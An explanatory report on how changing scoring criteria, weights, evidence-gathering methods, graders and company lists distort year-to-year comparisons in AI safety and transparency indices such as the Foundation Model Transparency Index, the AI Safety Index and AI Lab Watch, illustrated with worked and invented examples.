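# How changes in scoring criteria affect year-to-year comparisons in AI safety and transparency indices

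## The three indices and the reasons a score can change

An AI safety or transparency index is a published set of scores for several AI developers, based on one list of criteria. Three such indices rate the large AI companies: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. Each dated release of an index, or edition, has its own criteria, companies and cut-off date for evidence. Readers compare editions and conclude that a company, or the whole industry, has improved or got worse.

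The criteria of all three indices have changed between editions, so part of any rise or fall in scores may come from the measurement rather than from the companies. Rubric drift is a change between editions in the items, in what earns credit on them, in their weights, or in how graders apply them. How much of a reported trend remains after removing rubric drift depends on how each index works.

### What each index rates

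The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created it, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts it. Each of its 100 indicators is a single item, such as whether the developer discloses the computing power used in the final training run. A company earns one point or none on each, so totals run from 0 to 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that every indicator has a name, a brief definition, longer notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The definition and notes are the scoring criteria, and they matter more than the name for comparisons over time because the team can rewrite the notes without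 changing the name. The October 2023 edition covered ten companies, the May 2024 edition fourteen, and the December 2025 edition thirteen.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. For the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and arrange it by indicator in grading sheets. A panel of outside experts reads the sheets and gives each company a letter grade in each of six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and F is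 0. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, so that an A− from one reviewer and a B+ from another make 3.5, and then averages the domains into an overall score. The indicators organise the evidence that reviewers read but carry no points of their own.

The Future of Life Institute announced the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* on 11 December 2024 in a press release, *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024), although the list of past editions on the index's web page (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives November. Further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, and the number of companies grew by one each time, from six to nine.

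Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 and described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me" (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman, 2024). He lists actions that companies could take against extreme risks, scores each company on them in percentages, and combines the results using his own weights. In July 2025 the site had seven categories, with weights ranging from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment (AI Lab Watch, 2025). He warns there that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. He updated the page as he went, without numbered editions, but there is a sharp break in the record on 26 May 2025, when he replaced the old scorecard and redid its content from scratch (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman, 2025). The latest update that the Future of Life Institute found dates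 from 15 September 2025.

### Eight things that move a score

If a score falls from 50 in one edition to 45 in the next, the cause could be a change in any of eight things: the developer's conduct, the indicators, the strictness of the scoring criteria, the weights, the flagship model rated, the reporting method, the graders or, if the score is an average across companies, the companies included.

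Readers assume that a company's score changed because its conduct changed, and sometimes they are right. AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but Wan and colleagues report that it did not do so in 2025. Any index that scored the disclosure of those figures by the same criteria in both years would show a real decline in transparency.

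A company's score can also change when the list of indicators changes but the company does not. The 2025 transparency index has a new indicator on train-test overlap, meaning how much of the material used to test a model was already in its training data. No company disclosed this adequately. If an indicator like this replaces one that a company used to satisfy, the company loses a point. An easy new indicator can raise a score in the same way.

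An index can also keep an item but raise the standard for passing it. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists higher standards for several indicators among that year's changes, made so that what companies disclose is useful. A matching name therefore doesn't prove that an indicator was kept, meaning that its definition and criteria are the same in both editions.

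Weights work differently in each index. The transparency index has no formal weights, but topics with more items count for more in the score. Between 2024 and 2025, the team changed the number of items on the resources behind a model from 32 to 34, on the model from 33 to 30, and on its use from 35 to 36. The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain and lets each reviewer decide what counts most, so emphasis can change between editions without any change to the published method.

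AI Lab Watch publishes its category weights, so readers can see how much they affect the overall scores. In July 2025 Meta had 5% overall and xAI had 3%, although each company had one category score of 28, one of 2, one of 1 and four zeros. Meta's 28 was for boosting safety research, which counted for 14% of the total, and xAI's 28 was for sharing information about risks, which counted for 8%. Swapping those two weights would put xAI ahead of Meta.

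Each edition bases a company's scores on one flagship model, and companies release new models between editions. Wan and colleagues report that in 2023, developers with an open flagship, one whose weights anyone can download, generally scored higher, often because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing power. A company that moves its flagship from an open model to a closed one can lose points even if every document about the older model is still online. It is debatable whether this counts as a change in conduct, since the company chose to disclose less about its newest product but did not withdraw anything it had already published.

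A company's score also depends partly on luck, because a release may happen to fall before or after the cut-off date for evidence. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) on 8 November 2025, so the grades do not reflect the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

The reporting method is how the evidence is assembled, either by the company in its own report or by the index team from what it can find. For the transparency index, the team gathered the evidence in 2023, companies wrote reports in 2024, and 2025 used a mixture of the two. In 2025, the companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the others, which Wan and colleagues attribute largely to the effort that companies make. The gap alone doesn't show how much the method adds to a score, because companies that already disclose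 a lot may also be the ones willing to write a report.

The AI Safety Index has a smaller version of the problem in its survey. xAI answered in the winter of 2025 but not in 2026. Not answering affected xAI's score in two ways, because reviewers had less evidence about the company and because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators.

Scores can change when the panel does, because graders differ in severity. Three of the seven graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jessica Newman, were not on the seven-member panel in 2026. The other four served on both panels. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a domain's average fell because the returning reviewers gave lower marks or because a newcomer marks harder. Axios' *AI companies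 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. That caution has some force for the level of the grades but less for the trend, because a panel that is equally severe in every edition lowers the grades in each one alike.

Changing which companies an index includes affects only its average score, but the average is what headlines report. The Future of Life Institute chose its 2026 companies by their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability, by their continued investment in frontier systems and by region. None of these criteria measures safety, so a newly added company may score high or low. All four companies that the Stanford team scored for the first time in 2025 finished below that year's average.

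### Splitting the headline average

The headline average is the mean score of all companies in an edition, whichever companies those are. Matched companies are the ones scored in both of the editions under comparison. With these two terms the change in the average splits exactly into three parts:

change in headline average = change among matched companies + effect of companies that entered + effect of companies that left

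The change among matched companies is their mean in the later edition minus their mean in the earlier one. The effect of entrants is the later headline average minus the later matched mean, and the effect of leavers is the earlier matched mean minus the earlier headline average. These three add up to the change in the headline average, because the matched means cancel.

In an invented example, an index rates companies out of 100 in two editions. Alder appears in both, Birch only in the first and Cedar only in the second.

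| Invented company | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 64 |
| Birch | 40 | not rated |
| Cedar | not rated | 20 |
| Headline average | 50 | 42 |

The headline average falls by 8 points, even though Alder, the only company scored in both editions, rises by 4. Adding Cedar lowers the second edition's average from 64 to 42, an effect of −22. Dropping Birch, whose low score had reduced the first edition's average from 60 to 50, has an effect of +10. The sum is 4 − 22 + 10 = −8.

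The size of each effect depends on how many companies join or leave and how much their scores differ from the others'. The entrants' effect equals their share of the later edition multiplied by the difference between their mean score and the matched companies' mean. Cedar makes up half of the second edition and scores 44 points below Alder, so its effect is −22 points. In an edition of ten companies, the same newcomer would lower the average by 4.4 points if the nine matched companies had a mean of 64.

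The identity isolates only one of the eight causes, the change in which companies are included, and leaves the other seven mixed together in the matched term. Alder's 4-point gain could come from better conduct, an easier criterion or a more lenient grader.

### The same sentence, a lower score

A second invented case shows how strictness affects the matched term. Take the indicator "Does the developer disclose how many people tested the model for safety before release?" In the first edition, any number or range earns the point, so a company gets it for a single sentence on its website, "More than fifty specialists tested the model before release."

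In the next edition, the question keeps its wording, but a head count is no longer enough. The notes now require the number of testers, the hours they worked and the share who came from outside the company. The sentence on the company's website is unchanged, but it now earns nothing. If the next edition tightens ten of 100 indicators in this way, and the company had passed all ten with similar sentences, its total drops by ten points even though its website has not changed.

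If the company does edit the page to add that the testers worked 4,000 hours, it still scores zero because it doesn't give the outside share. The published series then shows a decline over a period when the company began disclosing more.

Tightening the criterion may have been right. A bare head count is weak evidence of careful testing, and a point that every company earns with one vague sentence no longer distinguishes between them. But the stricter score can describe the second year better and still not be comparable with the first year's score. Back-scoring, or grading the earlier year's documents against the newer criteria, would give the old sentence a zero as well and show that the disclosure had not become worse.

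### Who relies on the trends

Index authors compare editions themselves. Wan and colleagues write that the value of an index depends on having several editions that clarify trends over time, and they report that the progress made in 2024 has deteriorated. The Future of Life Institute presents its 2026 edition as a record of how each company's practices evolve, reasoning that its indicators are largely stable, and prints the previous grade beneath each new one.

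Journalists report these movements. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. In the previous edition, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so a small change in any of the eight causes could have reordered those places. People also make claims about trends without citing an index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the state of AI, includes a statement by its co-chairs that "frontier labs are disclosing less". A lower average score on a harder test would not be enough to support that claim about the labs' conduct.

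According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index contributed to the European Union's requirements for general-purpose AI models and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. That edition could show lawmakers only one year's results. The group now draws on three editions. On many topics, it does not expect market forces to improve transparency, and it thinks this warrants considering government intervention. The case for intervention is easier to make if disclosure is getting worse than if it is merely low.

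Companies also respond to the indices. Several set up internal processes for the 2024 transparency index, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he has an interest in saying so. Mistral, which finished last in 2026, objected in the same article that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A company whose score falls after it publishes more has a different complaint, and less reason to publish more the next time.

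## Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2024: the same indicators, a different way of gathering evidence

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Both editions used the same 100 indicators, so changes to the list cannot explain the rise, and the team says it kept the same standard for awarding each point. But the team searched for the information itself in 2023, while companies wrote reports for the 2024 edition. Information that companies first published through those reports accounts for about two-thirds of the rise.

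### How the first edition scored companies

For the first edition, the Stanford CRFM team chose ten companies and a flagship model for each, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI and Llama 2 for Meta. It searched public documents by a fixed protocol and counted only what the company itself had published by 15 September 2023. To earn a point, a company had to state the information explicitly or link to it. Some indicators required very little, and all ten companies earned the point for stating what kind of input their model accepts. For 18 indicators, including the one on how a model's uses divide among market sectors, no company earned the point.

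Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 1,000 scoring decisions in total. They agreed on 85.2% of them and settled the other 148 by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object, and could cite only information that was public by the cut-off date. Eight companies objected, contesting an average of 8.75 scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points.

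Meta came first with 54 points and Amazon last with 12. Scores were lowest on the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power. AI21 Labs, Amazon and Inflection earned none of the 32 points available there.

### What changed in the second edition

Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes the new procedure, in which companies would themselves report the relevant information for each of the 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) gives several reasons for the change. Searching for the information takes researchers a lot of work, and they can miss documents. A passage written for another purpose may answer an indicator only indirectly, which leaves more to the grader's judgement. A search also gives a company no opportunity to disclose anything new.

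*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) combined entries from nine developers in its illustrative report because most of the companies already scored had disclosed nothing on more than half of the indicators.

The team asked 19 companies for reports and 14 agreed, including eight of the original ten. Cohere and Inflection declined. Two researchers scored each report, and the companies then had several weeks to respond by email and video call. In 2024, a company that narrowly missed a point could earn it by publishing the missing detail, whereas in 2023 it could only argue that its existing documents were good enough.

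Companies also chose their own flagship models. Bommasani and colleagues told them to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. The team acknowledges that it could not check these choices, and that a company might pick its most transparent model to raise its score.

### The eight companies in both editions

The 2023 scores below are sums from that edition's indicator tables. For 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the team's launch post, gives the totals for AI21 Labs and OpenAI. The 2024 paper gives the top score, the gains for Hugging Face and Amazon, and the mean scores for all 14 companies (57.93) and the six newcomers (57.5). Those means correspond to totals of 811 and 345 points, so the eight companies in both editions scored 466 points in total, an average of 58.25.

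| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Hugging Face | 53 | 85 | +32 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and Stability AI (mean) | 44.3 | 54.0 | +9.8 |
| Mean of the eight matched companies | 39.4 | 58.3 | +18.9 |
| Headline average | 37.0 | 57.9 | +20.9 |

The average for companies scored in both years rose by about 19 points, and the headline average rose by about 21. Losing Cohere and Inflection, which scored 34 and 21 in 2023, added 2.4 points to the headline change, and the six newcomers reduced it by 0.3. So the change in which companies took part explains only about a tenth of the headline rise.

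The gains are uneven. AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon account for 111 of the 151 points that the eight companies gained in total, and the other five gained 8 points each on average. It is also doubtful whether Hugging Face's two scores are comparable, because they cover models from different collaborations. In 2023 the team scored Hugging Face on BLOOMZ, which it built with the BigScience research collaboration. In 2024 the team scored it on StarCoder, a BigCode model, jointly with BigCode and the software company ServiceNow. Without Hugging Face, the average gain falls to 17 points.

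Only AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI had the same flagship in both editions, so AI21's gain of 50 points and OpenAI's gain of 1 were for models the team had already scored. OpenAI changed one answer. AI21 had earned no points in 2023 for the resources used to build its model. During the 2024 process, it published the model's first model card, a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs, along with figures for training compute and emissions.

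For the other five companies, a new flagship could raise or lower the score. Access to training data, which has two indicators, is the only topic on which the average fell, from 20% of the available points to 7%. In 2023 Hugging Face and Stability AI each earned both points, for a total of four out of a possible 20. In 2024 the total was two out of 28, both earned by the Hugging Face entry. Stability AI lost its two points when it switched from an image model to a video model. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the fall to the legal risk of disclosing training data. That risk may explain why Stability AI earned nothing for its newer model, but the average fell because one company changed its flagship and the index covered 14 companies instead of 10.

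### How much of the rise was new information

The team recorded which disclosures were new, meaning that the information was not public when the 2024 process began. Every company made new disclosures, covering 233 indicators in total, or an average of 16.6 per company. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them, the 2024 average would have been about 44.

The largest number of new disclosures concerned data labour, the people who write, label or rate training material. Many others concerned computing power. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used, and four disclosed their energy use. The average score on this topic rose from 17% to 51%. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tonnes of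 carbon dioxide equivalent.

The 233 disclosures earned about 199 points, or 14.2 per company, so roughly one in seven did not meet the criteria. For example, several companies gave assurances that their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage, but this was not enough for the point on wages.

New information accounts for all but about 7 points of the headline rise. Part of the remainder comes from the change in companies. The rest could come from new flagships, from documents published between September 2023 and February 2024, or from documents that the 2023 search missed. The last two possibilities matter for AI21 Labs. New information made up roughly half of its 75 points, so about 37 points rested on material that was already public, but the same model had scored only 25 a few months earlier. The difference of around 12 points must have come from documents that AI21 published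 in the interval, or that the team had overlooked or read differently the first time.

### Points for saying that something was not done

Under the rules of both editions, a company could usually earn a point by stating that it did not engage in the practice an indicator covered. The 2023 paper called such statements "exceedingly rare". A form with 100 questions makes them much more likely, because a company must answer each one or leave it blank.

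OpenAI's single extra point, on the detection of machine-generated content, seems to be an example. Its one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a detection tool because the tool was inaccurate, and therefore could not detect text written by GPT-4.

The effect was largest on data labour, which has seven indicators, including wages, working conditions and where the workers live. The average score on these rose from 17% to 50%. Three entries, Microsoft, Mistral and the Hugging Face group, said they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the other 11 companies averaged 36%. Those percentages correspond to a total of 49 points for all 14 companies and 28 for the 11, so the other three must have earned all seven points each.

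This rule added very little to the overall rise. The three companies' 21 labour points make up 1.5 points of the 2024 headline average. The matched comparison hardly changes, because Microsoft and Mistral were new to the index in 2024 and Hugging Face had already earned six of the seven points in 2023, when volunteers provided data for its model.

The rule matters more when the labour score is read alone. A company's disclosure that it used no outside workers is useful, but it earned the company seven points, including one for wages it did not pay. Among the companies that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them, although the average labour score of 50% suggests that companies had become fairly open about the people they hire to label data. Several companies asked the team to mark some indicators "not applicable", which would have avoided the problem,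 but each indicator could score only one or zero.

Companies could also lose points for failing to disclose that they had not done something. Several developers of open models applied no safety measures to the model itself and did not say so. Bommasani and colleagues note that these companies often scored nothing on the indicators for such measures. Two companies with identical practices could therefore get different scores depending on how carefully they filled in the report.

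### Whether the scoring criteria moved

The 2024 edition nominally keeps all 100 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues say the standard for each one is the same and refer readers to the notes published with the first edition. They also say they left the thresholds unchanged in 2024 to keep comparisons clear, but might raise them later.

It is harder to establish that the graders applied the notes the same way in both years. The two researchers agreed on 85.3% of decisions in 2024, almost exactly the 2023 rate. This suggests that the criteria were about as ambiguous as before, but it doesn't show that the grading was equally strict, since two graders can become more lenient together and still agree.

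The companies that kept the same flagship model are better evidence of whether grading became easier. Across the 13 large topics that the 2024 paper compares, OpenAI's score was unchanged on 12 and Meta's on ten. If the graders had become noticeably more generous, both companies should have gained points across many topics for documents that had hardly changed. Two companies are a small sample, but their scores show no sign that grading became more lenient overall.

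The team changed how it treated missing evidence. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave credit for passages that the company had not thought would satisfy an indicator. In 2024 they took the company's report at face value and gave a zero for any indicator the company did not claim to meet. On its own, this change would make 2024 scores lower than 2023 scores for the same documents. Google, for example, lost two points on data, and Anthropic lost one on labour and one on basic facts about the model. Both companies had new flagship models, though, so the losses could equally reflect thinner documentation for those models.

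The two editions also differ in what counts as a public document. In 2024, a statement in a company's report earned credit even if it appeared nowhere else, because the team published the report. An indicator could therefore become much easier to meet even if its notes stayed exactly the same.

### Two readings of the rise

The improvement was arguably real, because the index measures what the public can find out, and the public could find out more in May 2024 than in October 2023. For example, people could now look up how much energy went into Writer's model in a report that Writer had checked and approved. It shouldn't matter that a questionnaire prompted the disclosure, since a law requiring companies to publish the same facts would also prompt disclosure, and the gain in transparency would still be real. Gathering the facts in one place also has some value. Bommasani and colleagues question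 whether information counts as transparent if a systematic search fails to find it.

One argument against comparing the two editions is that they measured different things. The 2023 scores reflect what companies had disclosed without a request from the index team, while the 2024 scores reflect what they disclosed after the team sent them 100 questions, told them where they had fallen short and let them try again. Some of the extra points were also easy to earn. The average score on policies for how models should behave rose from 23% to 69%. Bommasani and colleagues call greater transparency about policies "a relatively light lift", because a company need only say whether it has a policy and, if so, how it enforces it. On this view, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one largely because AI21 put more work into its report.

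In 2024, developers also had to agree to take part to receive a score. Cohere and Inflection declined and were dropped from the index, whereas under the 2023 method the team would have scored them from public documents. If both had been included with their 2023 scores, the 2024 average would have been 54 instead of 58.

Both arguments are sound, but they are about different questions. The public did learn more, and the 14.2 points from new information are a fair estimate of how much more. Those points don't show that companies had become more inclined to disclose things voluntarily. A better measure of that is the 2024 average without the new information, which was about 44, compared with 37 the year before. This 7-point gap probably still overstates the change, since it also reflects the change in which companies were scored and any documents that the first search missed. If the eight matched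 companies gained as much from new information as the average company did, less than 5 points of their 19-point gain came from anything else.

Bommasani and colleagues also seem to have been cautious about the trend. In the paper that reports the 21-point rise, they write that transparency among foundation model developers has been declining for several years and that this is unlikely to reverse in the near term. By the 2025 edition, AI21 Labs had dropped the compute figures it had disclosed for the index.

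## Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025: how 91 of 100 indicators changed

For the December 2025 edition, the team changed 91 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues count 55 completely new indicators and 36 made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The team kept the other nine.

Stanford CRFM presented the 2023 index as a frame of reference for judging whether developers become more or less transparent over time, but also promised to adjust the indicators in later versions as the field evolved. Those aims conflict, because tracking change over time calls for a fixed list. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues explained what might prompt changes. Companies had misread some indicators, which the team could split into clearer ones. Most companies already earned the point on many others, which the team could make harder. New subjects were also emerging, such as the reward models that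 developers use to grade another model's answers during training. The 2025 list has split indicators and higher thresholds, but no indicator devoted to reward models.

### Old and new rules side by side

Wan and colleagues give six reasons for the changes. The table gives an example of each.

| Reason | Example | Rule in 2023 and 2024 | Rule in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the bar | Capabilities | "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities" | "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training" | Harder |
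| Codifying reproducibility | Repeating a company's evaluation | No clear standard | Code and prompts must be public | Usually harder |
| Focusing on the largest items | Data sources | Sources of all the data | Five largest sources of each kind of data | Easier per question, but more questions |
| Allowing for information held by others | Energy used in training | A figure | A figure, or a statement that the company lacks it and who holds it | Easier |
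| Modernising | Agent protocols | Not asked | Name the protocols the model supports | New |
| Targeting organisations | Staff structure | Not asked | Disclose how the people who build and deploy the model are organised | New |

To set a higher standard, the team stopped giving credit for uninformative statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". A company now has to list the abilities it aimed for in post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a general model to particular tasks. Seven of the 13 companies did so. The others tended to list their models' strengths without making clear whether they had trained for them. The new indicator replaces two old ones, so a vague paragraph that once earned two points can now earn none.

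In 2025, two harder indicators replaced the one on data sources. One requires the share of each language in the training text, and the other requires the share of each subject area. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the scored report on IBM's Granite model, gave IBM the old point for naming 20 sources. To earn the new language point, a company has to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give the proportions to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* (2025) gives IBM that point for a breakdown that starts with English at 80% and French at 2.3%. The 20 names from 2024 would earn neither new point, although some of them could count towards new indicators on public and licensed data.

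To meet the reproducibility standard, a company must now publish both its test code and the prompts testers gave the model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for tests of capabilities, only IBM did it for tests of risk, and no company did it for tests of safety measures. A company that described its tests thoroughly but published no code might have passed under the old rule and would fail now. A company could also have failed under the old rule and pass now, because an unclear standard can produce zeros that a clear one would not.

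The third reason was that companies disclosed nothing on several topics when the index asked for everything. The 2025 edition asks for only the five largest items, and the team was lenient about how companies ranked them. The same limit applies to distribution channels, products and business customers, and it makes each question easier. The team also split the old indicator on data sources, which covered all the data with one point, into separate questions about public datasets, licensed data, data from the company's own users, new data made by people, and synthetic data, which other models generate. A company that discloses only its public datasets can now earn one point out of five, but would have earned none under the old rule. Disclosing everything can earn a company five points instead of one. Few companies disclose that much, and only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

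The fourth change lets developers earn points by explaining why information is missing. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company may not know how much electricity those computers used, so the team now awards the point if the developer says so and names the company that would know. The team also generally awards the point if the developer makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM, for example, earned the point for licensed data compensation without publishing any amounts. It said that it pays three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth, Webhose, prohibits disclosure.

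Under this rule, the public learns who holds a fact, which could help a regulator request it, but doesn't learn the fact itself. Writer earned all five points on usage data in 2025, although Wan and colleagues write that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. They also note that companies selling to businesses, such as Writer and IBM, say they lack this information because their customers hold it. Writer probably earned some of its points by disclosing this.

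The top-five limit and the credit for missing information both came partly from the team's conversations with the companies, and both make points easier to earn. Both can be justified, because a list of a thousand minor data sources wouldn't be useful and a company can't publish an electricity figure that its cloud provider doesn't disclose. But the companies' influence is a reason not to assume that the rewrite only made the index stricter.

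The last two reasons produced indicators on new subjects, some easy to satisfy and others hard. Nine companies earned the point for agent protocols, which are standards that let an AI system connect to outside tools or other systems, and some did so just by naming the protocols they support. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff who work on their flagship model, and all three wrote their own reports. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of information is unlikely to be public already, so the index team would seldom find it by searching.

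### Which nine indicators stayed the same

The text of the 2025 paper gives the number of indicators kept but does not list them. Comparing the new list with the old definitions in IBM's 2024 report helps identify which ones may have been kept. Among the indicators on the resources behind a model, five have identical definitions: development time, computing hardware, energy use, model stages and model objectives.

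An identical definition doesn't by itself make an indicator comparable from year to year. The indicators on development time and hardware have new names that limit them to the final training run, and a company can now earn the energy point by naming who holds the figure. Model stages and model objectives are the best candidates for comparison among the five. They cover the steps the developer took to build the model and the purpose of each step, a topic Wan and colleagues describe as largely unchanged.

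The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also reports retaining one earlier indicator on the model's impact, which covers the developer's own products that use the model, and one on its behaviour policy, which covers what the model may and may not do. The products indicator now requires disclosure of the top five, which suggests that "retained" does not always mean unchanged.

The same caution applies to the paper's examples of companies that disclosed less in 2025. Wan and colleagues introduce them as a comparison on the nine unchanged indicators, but the examples cover 13: data size, training compute, hardware, compute provider, energy, carbon emissions, instructions for data workers, model stages, model objectives, open weights, versioning, behaviour policy and enforcement of usage rules. At least four of these must have changed. Training compute changed because companies could meet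 the old indicator with any figure whose scope was clear, while the new list has separate indicators for the final run and for the total including experiments. Data size also changed, since the 2025 notes exclude data that the developer acquired but did not use.

Some examples remain valid despite these changes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025, which is a loss of information however the indicator is worded. But anyone calculating a trend from the kept indicators needs the exact list and has to compare the notes as well as the definitions.

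### Why the wording does not show whether the index became harder

Counting how many rules became harder or easier would not show which way scores should move. A stricter rule lowers the average only if some companies passed the old rule and fail the new one. Raising the standard for capabilities did not lower the score of a company that already described its post-training in detail. Relaxing a rule has no effect unless companies make use of it. AI21 Labs answered a question about environmental impact in 2025 by pointing to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes, but Wan and colleagues list it among the ten companies that disclosed none of the key environmental information.

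The count of 55, 36 and 9 also leaves out the indicators the team removed. The old list had separate indicators on the copyright status of training data and on whether the data contained personal information. IBM scored zero on both in 2024, and Stanford CRFM names copyright and personal information among the topics on which companies were opaque in both earlier editions. No 2025 indicator is devoted to either topic, and removing an indicator that most companies fail raises their scores.

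Adding 55 questions could have lowered scores if companies found them unusually difficult. Wan and colleagues give pass counts for seven indicators that they describe as added or that belong to a new topic.

| New indicator | Companies earning the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Organisation of staff | 3 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
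| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Agent protocols | 9 |
| Roadmap for future models | 9 |

The companies earned 36 of the 91 available points, or 40%, on one group of seven new indicators. They earned 43% on the seven indicators in post-deployment monitoring, a new topic that includes rewards for finding flaws and reports of misuse. The pass rate across all 14 was 41%, the same as the average for the whole 2025 list, so these new indicators were no harder than the rest. However, they make up only a quarter of the additions, and they can't show what the same companies would have scored on the indicators that the team dropped.

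Another change probably made points easier to earn without altering any rule. For the first time, the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. The example for the amount of computing in the final training run gives a number of operations and cites published guidance on how to measure them. Companies that wrote their own reports could follow the format, and Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer did. Companies that know what graders want are more likely to provide it, which is good for transparency but makes scores harder to compare with those from earlier years, when companies had no examples.

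The rewrite seems to have made grading more consistent. The two graders agreed on 89.4% of decisions, up from 85.3% in 2024. Clearer criteria could explain the increase, but so could reports with many blank answers, because graders rarely disagree about a blank. The team also standardised some criteria across companies after the first round of scoring, which changed a few scores.

Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 criteria would measure the effect of the stricter rules more directly, but it would be less fair on the new questions. Nobody asked companies for a staff structure or a roadmap in 2024, so their reports would get a zero for omitting information they might have been willing to disclose.

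### How a merger changes the weights

A topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has, so merging two indicators halves the weight of what they covered, and splitting one in two doubles it, even if the team never decided to change any weights.

None of the three domains (resources, model and use) grew or shrank by more than three indicators. Applying the companies' average pass rate in each domain to the old domain sizes raises the 2025 average score by only about a third of a point. The contents of the domains changed much more. For example, the indicators for change logs and terms of use moved from the use domain to the model domain. All 13 companies earned both points in 2025, so every company's model score now includes two points that would previously have counted toward its use score.

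The 2025 index merged risks, limitations and trustworthiness, which had been three topics within one domain, into a single topic. The old risk topic gave separate credit for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias, and malicious uses, such as disinformation. The new topic treats limitations and trustworthiness as kinds of risk and has one indicator for evaluating them all. Wan and colleagues describe five separate questions in the old risk topic, and limitations and trustworthiness must have had at least one each, so five indicators now cover what at least seven covered before. Two of the five current indicators concern outside evaluators.

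Suppose one company tests its model for bias and disinformation before release and publishes the results, while another tests only for disinformation. Under the old rules, the first company would score one point higher. With one indicator for all risk evaluation, the two would tie if the graders accepted the narrower test, and the first company would lose its lead without disclosing any less. If the graders required both tests, the second company would lose its only point for evaluation.

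There is a good argument for merging the risk indicators, because companies classify risks in different ways and a fixed list of categories can penalise a company for using its own. The team now asks each company to disclose which risks it considered and whether it tested for them. The team also added points for related subjects, such as risk thresholds and incident reporting. Risk may carry as much weight in the index as before, but less of that weight now depends on what companies publish about their own tests before release.

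Data labour lost more weight than risk did, going from seven indicators in 2024 to about three now. One indicator covers workers' pay, location and protections, and a company has to disclose all three to earn the point. Under the notes, a company can also earn it by saying it is not aware of these practices. Read literally, this means a company that discloses pay and location but not protections gets zero, while one that says it doesn't know gets the point.

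The merger also limits the credit a company gets for using no data workers, which had inflated some labour scores in 2024. IBM earned 12 points for data acquisition in 2025. Three of them, including two marked "not applicable", were for telling the index team that it had not acquired any new human-generated data, and two were for saying that it does not train on its customers' data.

### Whether the new list describes transparency better

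Developers of open models have a particular reason to object to the original criteria. Outsiders can examine and rebuild a model if its weights, code and training data are released, but from a statement about the data they learn only what the company chose to say. Because every question was worth one point, a developer could release a great deal and still score below one that had written more policies. On this view, the original index partly measured documentation rather than transparency.

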